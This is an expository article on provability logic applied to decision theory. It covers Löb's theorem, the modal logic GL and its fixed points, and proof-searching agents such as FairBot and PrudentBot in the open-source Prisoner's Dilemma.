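# Provability logic in decision theory: modelling agents that reason about their own and each other's choices

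## Programs that reason about programs, and what Löb's theorem says

Provability logic is the part of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It grew out of theorems by Kurt Gödel in the 1930s and Martin Löb in the 1950s, and took its present form in the 1970s. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its preferences and beliefs. Provability logic applies to decision theory when the agent is a computer program with access to its own source code or another program's. A program's behaviour is then a mathematical question, and the agent can look for a proof of the answer before it acts. This reasoning is circular when the agent reasons about itself, or about a program that is also looking for a proof about the agent. Provability logic makes such circular reasoning precise and often lets one calculate what the programs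 will do.

Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and from the discussion forum LessWrong, so many of the results first appeared as blog posts. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire explained that the institute's papers often cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, because it is the basic case of an algorithm that has to treat its own output as another fact about the world.

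### Newcomb's problem as a program

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1960. An agent can take both of two boxes or only box 2. Box 1 always holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box 2, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Some people reason that the contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Others point out that people who take only box 2 usually get $1,000,000, while those who take both usually don't.

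Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turned the story into code, using an idea developed with Vladimir Nesov. In outline:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                         # the choice
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

U() is the universe program and A() is the agent program inside it. An output of 1 means "take box 2 only" and an output of 2 means "take both". The first call to A() represents the prediction, and the second represents the choice. Since A() is deterministic and takes no input, both calls return the same number, so U() returns either 1,000,000 or 1,000. A payoff of 1,001,000 would require A() to return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. A() has access to the source of both programs, and the problem is to write an A() that makes U() return as much as possible,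 ideally without knowing in advance which U() it will face.

### Two programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With typical numbers the payoffs are these, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 2 each. Only the order of the payoffs matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes this order as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is for mutual defection, and S is for cooperating with a defector. In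 a one-shot game the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied the one-shot game between programs. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D. The payoffs are the same as before, but the argument for defection no longer works, because it holds the opponent's action fixed, and a player who submits a different program may also change what the opponent's program returns.

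A program that reasons about how an opponent will respond needs to refer to its own text, because that text is the opponent's input. It can do this by quining. The program stores a template of itself with a gap, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template, and carrying out the instruction rebuilds the full text. This avoids storing a complete quotation of the program inside itself, which is impossible because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that surrounds it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that quining is always possible, so a rule such as "cooperate if the opponent's source is identical to mine" can be written as an ordinary program.

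A program can find out what its opponent will do by running it, but if both programs do this, the first starts the second, which starts the first again, and no call ever returns. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes one solution, in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. The other solution is to search for proofs about what the opponent will do. A proof is a finite text, and it can be checked without running the program it is about, by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program that checks every candidate proof of up to a million characters will therefore finish, however long it takes, even if its opponent is doing the same thing.

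A search with no limit on proof length never ends if no proof exists. Slepnev avoided this by giving A() a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. A() can then learn whether a sentence has a proof by asking the oracle whether an unlimited search for one would stop. Barasz and colleagues treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than as programs that run, so an agent cooperates if a certain proof exists, whether or not any machine could establish that it does. Both approaches remove running time from the problem, leaving only the question of what is provable.

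### Arithmetic about proofs

These agents look for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. Gödel showed in 1931 how to express claims about proofs in arithmetic by giving every formula and every proof a code number. "The number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code number x" is then a statement about numbers that can be checked by calculation, and PA can express it. Runs of programs can be coded too, so PA can also express "A() returns 1".

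For a sentence φ, the notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ". This differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a remark in ordinary mathematics, made from outside the theory, that such a proof exists. □φ is a sentence that can itself appear as a line in a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions, due to Löb, that connect the two:

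- **(a)** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can verify it line by line.
- **(b)** PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). A proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ together make a proof of χ, with one line added.
- **(c)** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind (a), carried out inside PA.

The diagonal lemma lets sentences refer to themselves, much as quining does for programs. For every property C(x) of numbers, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B if and only if the code number of B has property C". To construct B, let diag(n) be the code number of the sentence obtained by inserting the number n into the formula with code number n. Let D(x) be the formula C(diag(x)), let d be its code number, and let B be the sentence D(d). Then B is equivalent to C(diag(d)), and diag(d) is by definition the code number of D(d), which is B.

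Gödel applied this to unprovability and obtained a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. G is then true, because it holds exactly when PA does not prove it.

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA therefore creates no contradiction, so the resulting theory is consistent but unsound.

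The second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to doubt PA. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it. Work on proof-searching agents usually assumes that the theory they use is sound. Under that assumption, an agent that finds a proof of "my opponent cooperates" is never wrong about its opponent. The second theorem limits how much of that reliability the agent can prove in the same theory.

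### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts PA accepts every sentence of the form □φ → φ: if φ has a proof, then φ is true. It would be natural to expect PA to prove all of these sentences, or at least the harmless ones. Löb's theorem states that it proves almost none of them:

*If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.*

So PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ, in which case the conditional follows trivially. If PA neither proves nor refutes φ, it doesn't prove this conditional either.

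The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

1. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by applying (a) to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by (c).
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
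8. PA ⊢ ψ, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ, from line 8 by (a).
10. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ. The argument uses the supposition only at line 7, to get from a proof of φ to φ itself. The remaining lines use the circular definition of ψ to complete the derivation.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

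Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. It is, because PA proves H ↔ □H, hence □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. The definition of H alone does not seem to settle this, since neither a provable and true H nor an unprovable and false H looks contradictory.

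The same thing happens with programs. Suppose A() returns 1 if PA proves that A() returns 1, and otherwise returns 2. PA can prove from the source code alone that if it is provable that A() returns 1, then A() returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that A() returns 1, so A() does return 1. This may be surprising, since any proof would seem to have to establish first that a proof exists. There is no infinite regress because the proof goes through ψ and never has to trace A()'s own search step by step.

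### The logic GL and the theories PA+n

Proofs like the ten lines above use very little arithmetic. They need the three conditions, ordinary propositional reasoning and sentences that refer to themselves. Logicians have therefore split off the part that concerns □ and called it GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of propositional letters, ⊥, the usual connectives and □. It has these axioms:

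- every propositional tautology
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The two rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A from a theorem A. The last axiom is the form of Löb's theorem that PA itself proves. Condition (c), □A → □□A, is not listed because it follows from the rest.

The logic also omits □A → A, which holds in most logics of knowledge, and this one cannot be added consistently. If it were an axiom for every A, then □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem. The second rule would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow.

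It is fairly easy to show that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse. If GL does not prove a formula, some choice of arithmetical sentences turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is a sentence for which PA does not prove that either it or its negation has a proof in PA. The short list above therefore leaves out no general law of this kind about provability in PA. *A primer on provability logic* recommends using Solovay's theorem to show that GL proves a formula by arguing informally about PA and arbitrary sentences, without using GL's axioms.

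GL is useful for decision theory because it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell for any formula whether GL proves it. No algorithm can do this for PA. If a group of agents can be described using only □ and the connectives, we can compute what they do, even when their definitions refer to one another, because GL gives every such definition a unique solution, called its fixed point. However, GL cannot express how long a proof is, or "for every opponent". Expressing the second requires quantifiers, and in 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that once they are allowed, no list of axioms that an algorithm could generate captures exactly what PA proves about its own provability.

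Some agents need a theory slightly stronger than PA, and Barasz and colleagues use a sequence of such theories. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which can be written as ¬□□⊥. Each later theory adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent, written with one more box.

A program that ignores its input and always defects shows why the extra axiom matters. PA easily proves that this program defects, but it does not prove that *there is no proof* that the program cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the program cooperates. Ruling this out requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA+1 takes as an axiom. GL can handle the stronger theories without any new symbols. For example, PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, which is written in GL as □(¬□⊥ → φ).

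### Actions the agent does not take

One answer to what A() should try to prove comes from updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai (2009) first proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though the name came later. In UDT, an agent treats its choice as the output of a piece of code. Every program that runs this code, or logically equivalent code, gets the same output. The agent should choose the output with the best consequences across all these programs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's calculation and the agent's own decision both run such code, so an output of 1 is worth 1,000,000 and an output of 2 is worth 1,000.

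UDT is called "updateless" because the agent still counts outcomes that its observations have ruled out when it evaluates a choice. In one of Dai's examples, an agent holds $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent can hand over the $100 but gets nothing in return. On tails, a predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that takes this as given and considers only what follows will keep its money. UDT instead evaluates the response to heads across both ways the coin could have landed. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that pays on heads ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends up with $100, so UDT pays. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to.

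To follow this advice, the agent has to compare the consequences of different outputs, including those it will not produce. Dai left estimating these consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The usual approach in causal decision theory is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, set the agent's action by hand, and see what changes downstream. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* objects that an accurate diagram would show the agent as a mass of transistors or neurons, with no single point labelled "action" at which to intervene.

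In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev (2010) proposed using proofs instead. The agent searches for theorems of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" and returns the a from the theorem with the highest u. For Newcomb's problem, these theorems are easy to find without using the source of A(). Substituting 1 for A() in the source of U() gives 1,000,000, and substituting 2 gives 1,000.

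But "if" here could mean either a material conditional or a counterfactual. The material conditional P → Q, the usual reading in logic, is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose Ann took the eight o'clock train this morning and got to work at nine. Then "if Ann took the ten o'clock train, she got to work at seven" is true as a material conditional, because she did not take the ten o'clock train, and it would be true with any other arrival time. A counterfactual is about what *would* have happened. If Ann had taken the ten o'clock train, she would have arrived at about eleven, so the claim that she would have arrived at seven is false.

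To choose between actions, a person needs to know what would happen if they took each one. Slepnev's agent instead looks for theorems that are material conditionals, because PA has no counterfactual ones. If A() in fact returns 1, then "if A() = 2, then U() = u" is true for every number u, because its first part is false. Slepnev noted in 2011 that for a computable universe such conditionals are also provable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can find the two sensible theorems, but it may also find spurious proofs, which are valid proofs of a conditional that holds only because the agent does not take the action.

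## How circular definitions get a single answer

Before asking whether proof-searching agents choose well, one needs a way to work out what they do at all when their definitions are circular.

### Definitions with no solution, or with two

Let p stand for "X cooperates with Y" and q for "Y cooperates with X". Suppose X does whatever Y does, so that p ↔ q. If Y also does whatever X does, substituting one definition into the other gives p ↔ p. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this, and the definitions don't determine which occurs. If Y instead does the opposite of X, then q ↔ ¬p, and substitution gives p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution.

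An earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge looks for combinations of actions that fit every player's rule. Barasz and colleagues found that in many interesting cases several combinations fit, or none does, so the proposal does not give an algorithm for playing the game.

An agent that searches for proofs cooperates if it is *provable* that its opponent cooperates, so its definition is p ↔ □q rather than p ↔ q. The box is enough to give every such definition exactly one solution.

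### The fixed point theorem

A formula is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a □. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p stands outside. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the central theorem in 1975:

*If φ(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula ψ, which does not contain p and has no letters that φ(p) lacks, such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ).*

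This ψ is the fixed point of φ(p). It is unique up to provable equivalence, by a companion theorem: if GL ⊢ χ ↔ φ(χ) as well, then GL ⊢ ψ ↔ χ.

The fixed point of φ(p) = □(p → q) is □q, so GL should prove □q ↔ □(□q → q). The left-to-right direction holds because q implies □q → q, and the right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom.

The same equivalence simplifies the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, which satisfied ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Its solution is □φ → φ. Substituting □φ → φ for ψ on the right gives □(□φ → φ) → φ, and replacing □(□φ → φ) with □φ turns this back into □φ → φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that self-reference is not really necessary here, since an ordinary formula can define anything that a modalized circular definition can.

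Actual agents are sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves through the diagonal lemma, not formulas of GL, so Barasz and colleagues also needed uniqueness in arithmetic. If PA proves that two arithmetical sentences satisfy the same modalized definition, then PA also proves that they are equivalent. The result therefore agrees with the solution that GL gives, no matter how a programmer achieves the self-reference.

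The theorem also covers several definitions that refer to one another, provided the letters they define occur only inside boxes. A proof posted beneath *A primer on provability logic* treats them like simultaneous equations. It solves the first definition for p₁ in terms of the other letters, substitutes the solution into the second, solves that for p₂, and so on. Modelling two agents takes only two letters, but modal UDT, a decision rule for problems with many possible outcomes, needs one for each action and one for each outcome.

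### Calculating on a chain of worlds

The theorem guarantees a solution, and we can quickly find out whether that solution is true by using a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world every sentence is either true or false, and the connectives work as usual. The sentence □φ is true at world n exactly when φ is true at every world with a lower number.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every sentence that starts with a box is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. Adding boxes delays the change:

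| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false |

World 0 therefore describes arithmetic as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, at world n, PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the sequence.

A world does not count as lower than itself. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses worlds of this kind to work out what agents do, and it connects this rule with the absence of □p → p from GL. At world 0, □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false there.

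All of GL's theorems hold at every world. Only Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, needs an argument. If □A is false at some world, then A is false at some lower world. There is a lowest world where A is false, because counting down from a natural number always ends. At that lowest world □A is true and A is false, so □A → A is false. Hence □(□A → A) is false at the world where we started, and the axiom holds there.

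The chain also shows why putting p inside a box removes both of the earlier problems. If p ↔ φ(p) and φ(p) is modalized, then the value of p at world n depends only on its values at lower worlds, so we can calculate it at world 0, then at world 1, and so on upwards. No step can produce a contradiction, because the value of p at a world never depends on itself. The solution is also unique. If two solutions differed, there would be a lowest world at which they differed, but they would agree at every world below it, and those lower values determine the value of p there.

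Three agents, each playing against a copy of itself, illustrate this. Both players run the same code on the same input, so they make the same choice, and a single letter p can stand for "the agent cooperates".

Take first an agent that cooperates if it is provable that its opponent cooperates. This is FairBot, from Barasz and colleagues' paper, and against itself it satisfies p ↔ □p:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
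|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | true | true | true | true |
| p | true | true | true | true |

Under the definition p ↔ □p, which has the form of Henkin's sentence, □p is automatically true at world 0 because there are no lower worlds, so p is true there too. At world 1, p is true at every lower world, so □p and p are both true again, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world. This definition therefore allows only cooperation, whereas p ↔ p allowed two answers.

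Now let the agent cooperate *unless* it is provable that its opponent cooperates, so that p ↔ ¬□p:

| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | true | false | false | false |
| p | false | true | true | true |

The bottom row is the exact opposite of the row for □⊥, so p, which is Gödel's sentence, is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

Finally, suppose the agent cooperates if it is provable that its opponent *defects*, so that p ↔ □¬p:

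| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬p | true | false | false | false |
| p | true | false | false | false |

Suppose p is defined by p ↔ □¬p. At world 0, □¬p is true, so p is true. Because ¬p is false at world 0, □¬p is false at every later world, and so is p. This makes p equivalent to □⊥, which is also true only at world 0.

We can now return to the pair of agents that had no solution. Let X cooperate if it is provable that Y cooperates, and let Y cooperate unless it is provable that X cooperates. Then p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p:

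| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □q | true | false | false | false |
| □p | true | true | false | false |
| p (X cooperates) | true | false | false | false |
| q (Y cooperates) | false | false | true | true |

From world 2 on, X defects and Y cooperates. Without boxes, this would violate X's rule, since X would have to copy Y. The boxes make it consistent with the rules, because Y cooperates but PA does not prove that it does.

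### Why the settled value is the true one

In every table the values eventually stop changing, and the same is true for every sentence without letters. The value of ⊥ never changes, and a combination of sentences stops changing once its parts have. A sentence □φ can change only once, from true to false, just after the first world where φ is false.

The settled value is the sentence's actual truth value in the natural numbers, and therefore determines what the agents do. Roughly, this is because the natural numbers lie beyond every world on the chain. If PA is sound, then PA+n is consistent for every n, whereas in each world some PA+n is inconsistent. But a single sentence contains only finitely many boxes, so from some world on its value no longer depends on which PA+n is the first to be inconsistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore determine the outcome of a match by assuming that PA is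 consistent, that PA with the axiom of its own consistency is consistent, and so on.

A more exact argument uses a theorem that Krister Segerberg proved in 1971. GL proves exactly those formulas that hold at every world of every finite tree of worlds, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all the worlds beneath it. Branches matter when a formula has letters, because different branches can give a letter different values. A sentence without letters has the same truth value at any two worlds whose longest descents are the same length. GL therefore proves such a sentence exactly when it holds at every world of the chain.

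Suppose □φ contains no letters. If φ holds at every world, then GL proves φ, so PA proves it and □φ is true. If φ first fails at world k, then □φ is true up to and including world k and false afterwards. ⊥ with k+1 boxes in front is true at the same worlds, so PA proves the two equivalent. The boxed ⊥ means that PA+k is inconsistent, which is false if PA is sound. In both cases, the settled value of □φ is its true value, and combining sentences with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this.

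The tables also show which theories can prove each result. PA proves a sentence without letters if it is true at every world, and PA+n proves it if it is true at world n and all higher ones. So in the match between X and Y, PA proves neither player's move, PA+1 proves only that X defects, and PA+2 and stronger theories also prove that Y cooperates.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues defined a class of agents to which this method always applies. In their framework, an agent X is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the code number of another agent Z gives a sentence, X(Z). X cooperates with Z if this sentence is true and defects if it is false.

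X is a *modal agent* if its action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts, against X itself and perhaps against some simpler agents Y₁, …, Yₙ. Formally, there must be a formula φ, with all its letters inside boxes, such that for every agent Z:

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

"Simpler" here means lower in rank. An agent of rank 0 uses no other agents, so it considers only what Z does against X. An agent of rank k may also use modal agents of rank below k. Since ranks are natural numbers, this dependence always comes to an end. The agents that always cooperate or always defect have rank 0, with formulas that ignore the opponent, and FairBot has rank 0 with the formula □Z(X). PrudentBot, another agent in the paper, also considers how its opponent treats the agent that always defects, so it has rank 1. (Arbital's *Modal combat* uses "rank" differently, for the greatest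 number of boxes nested inside one another.)

The extra agents are necessary for one natural goal, which is to cooperate with FairBot, provably in PA, while defecting against an agent that always cooperates. No agent of rank 0 can do both. Suppose that X has rank 0 and that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot has the proof it looks for, and so that FairBot cooperates with X. But PA proves the same about the agent that always cooperates. Since X's formula depends only on the opponent's action against X, it gives the same result in both cases. X must therefore cooperate with the agent that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more.

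An agent that uses proofs about its own action can still belong to the class. Its definition then has X(Z) on both sides, but X(Z) on the right is inside a box, so the fixed point theorem gives an equivalent definition with no X(Z) on the right.

Modal agents are easier to study than programs in general, partly because what two modal agents do against each other depends only on their formulas. The programming language, the scheme for numbering formulas and the method of self-reference make no difference. Barasz and colleagues prove this one rank at a time, starting from the lowest. For two agents X and Y, the results of matches against simpler agents are already settled, so they can be substituted into the formulas for X and Y. This leaves one modalized definition of X(Y), which by uniqueness has one solution.

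The other result is that a modal agent always treats *behaviourally equivalent* opponents alike. Barasz and colleagues call Y and Z behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent W, PA proves that Y and Z do the same against W. The result holds because a modal agent's formula mentions only its opponents' actions, and GL allows us to replace one sentence with a provably equivalent one even inside a box. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code is therefore not a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but defects against a reworded version that behaves identically.

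The equivalence has to be provable, not just true. Suppose one agent always cooperates and another cooperates if PA is consistent. Given that PA is consistent, both cooperate with everyone. FairBot cooperates only with the first, because PA does not prove its own consistency and so does not prove that the second cooperates. A modal agent's choice can therefore depend on how hard its opponent's behaviour is to prove, though not on how the opponent's code is written.

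### Computing the outcome

GL is decidable because an algorithm can test any formula by searching only trees of bounded depth for a world where the formula fails. This can be slow for formulas in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Many complexity theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time.

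Matches between modal agents avoid most of this difficulty. Once both formulas are in place, the letters for the two agents' actions have definitions, so there are no free letters whose values an algorithm has to try out, and there is only one chain to climb. The climb is also short. When we move up one world, a box stays true only if it was true before and the sentence inside it was true as well. A box that has become false stays false. If nothing changes from one world to the next, nothing will change later, so we can stop. With m different boxes, the values therefore settle by world m. For the match between X and Y, the whole calculation fits in a few lines of Python:

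```
box_p, box_q = True, True            # world 0
while True:
    p = box_q                        # X cooperates if q is provable
    q = not box_p                    # Y cooperates unless p is provable
    new = (box_p and p, box_q and q)
    if new == (box_p, box_q):        # nothing changed: settled
        break
    box_p, box_q = new               # move up one world
print(p, q)                          # False True
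```

The loop runs three times and gives the same answer as the table. It does not search for proofs, even though its result depends on which proofs exist.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that works out the outcome of a match between any two reasonably simple modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* reports that the program was fast enough for this despite GL's worst-case complexity, presumably because the formulas were short.

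A program of this kind calculates one match at a time, so it cannot establish a claim about all modal agents. Such claims need a proof, and researchers have begun to write these proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) contains such proofs for the agents of the original paper. Berns keeps provability unlimited, so the formalization does not include proof lengths. It also has no evaluator for running agents against one another. The fixed point theorem is part of another Lean project, *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*. That project follows a construction by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson, which also gives an efficient algorithm for writing down the fixed point.

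## Cooperation by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists found a program that cooperates safely in the one-shot game long before anyone applied provability logic to the game. J. V. Howard described it in 1988, R. Preston McAfee gave the same solution, and Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. The program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, uses quining to compare its opponent's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

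Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Tennenholtz noted that a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could score more by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against that program and leave it with at most 1 instead of 2.

If two programmers write CliqueBot with different variable names, or number their formulas differently, their programs defect against each other. Critch (2016) calls this kind of equality test "a fragile condition". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation.

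An argument from the 1960s suggests that cooperation should not require identical code. Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational will reason alike and reach the same decision, so each is effectively choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Many decision theorists doubt that similar abilities guarantee the same choice. Programs that can read each other's source code don't have to assume that they will choose alike, because each can look for a proof of what the other will do.

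### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If we write FB for FairBot, and X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z", the definition is:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does too. No program can therefore score more than 2 against FairBot, so two cooperating FairBots are in a Nash equilibrium. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) present this as the advance on earlier constructions, which needed the two programs to be identical or nearly so.

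Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself. If both players run the same code, this follows directly from Löb's theorem, as does the provability of Henkin's sentence. Barasz and colleagues also prove that two FairBots with different source code cooperate with each other. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the two programs' source code.
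2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call line 1 a Löbian circle. A proof that either program cooperates would make the other cooperate. The argument does not depend on how the programs are written.

The two FairBots can search for proofs in different theories, even ones that contradict each other. For example, one could use PA+1 and the other PA with the false axiom □⊥. Both theories contain PA, so each FairBot will accept any proof in PA, and the five-line argument still holds. However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. It would cooperate with an agent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that agent defects because PA is consistent.

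### Why the proof is not wishful thinking

PA derives line 4 from the fact that both programs are built to cooperate when they find a certain proof, without assuming that a provable sentence must be true. Neither program cooperates because it hopes that the other will. No such derivation is available when FairBot plays against DefectBot, the program that always defects. In that case, "If it is provable that DefectBot cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates" amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove.

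The proof of mutual cooperation has no counterpart for mutual defection, although mutual defection can seem just as self-consistent. If neither FairBot had a proof that the other cooperates, both would defect, and each would be right to do so. But a matching proof of mutual defection would need the line □¬B → ¬A (if it is provable that FairBot 2 defects, then FairBot 1 defects), which PA does not prove. FairBot 1 defects only if there is no proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. A proof that FairBot 2 defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

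Suppose instead that each program cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Then A ↔ ¬□¬B and B ↔ ¬□¬A, so PA proves □¬B → ¬A and □¬A → ¬B. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both programs defect. Löb's theorem leads to whichever action a proof triggers, which for FairBot is cooperation.

### PrudentBot and its second theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. It scores 2 in that match, although it could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point without losing FairBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if both of these hold:

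- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

In symbols, with PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The DefectBot test checks whether X's cooperation depends on what its opponent does. CooperateBot fails the test, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot and PA+1 can prove this.

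PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. If PrudentBot used PA to test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, FairBot would fail the test. PrudentBot would fail it too, since it defects against DefectBot for the same reason, so two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

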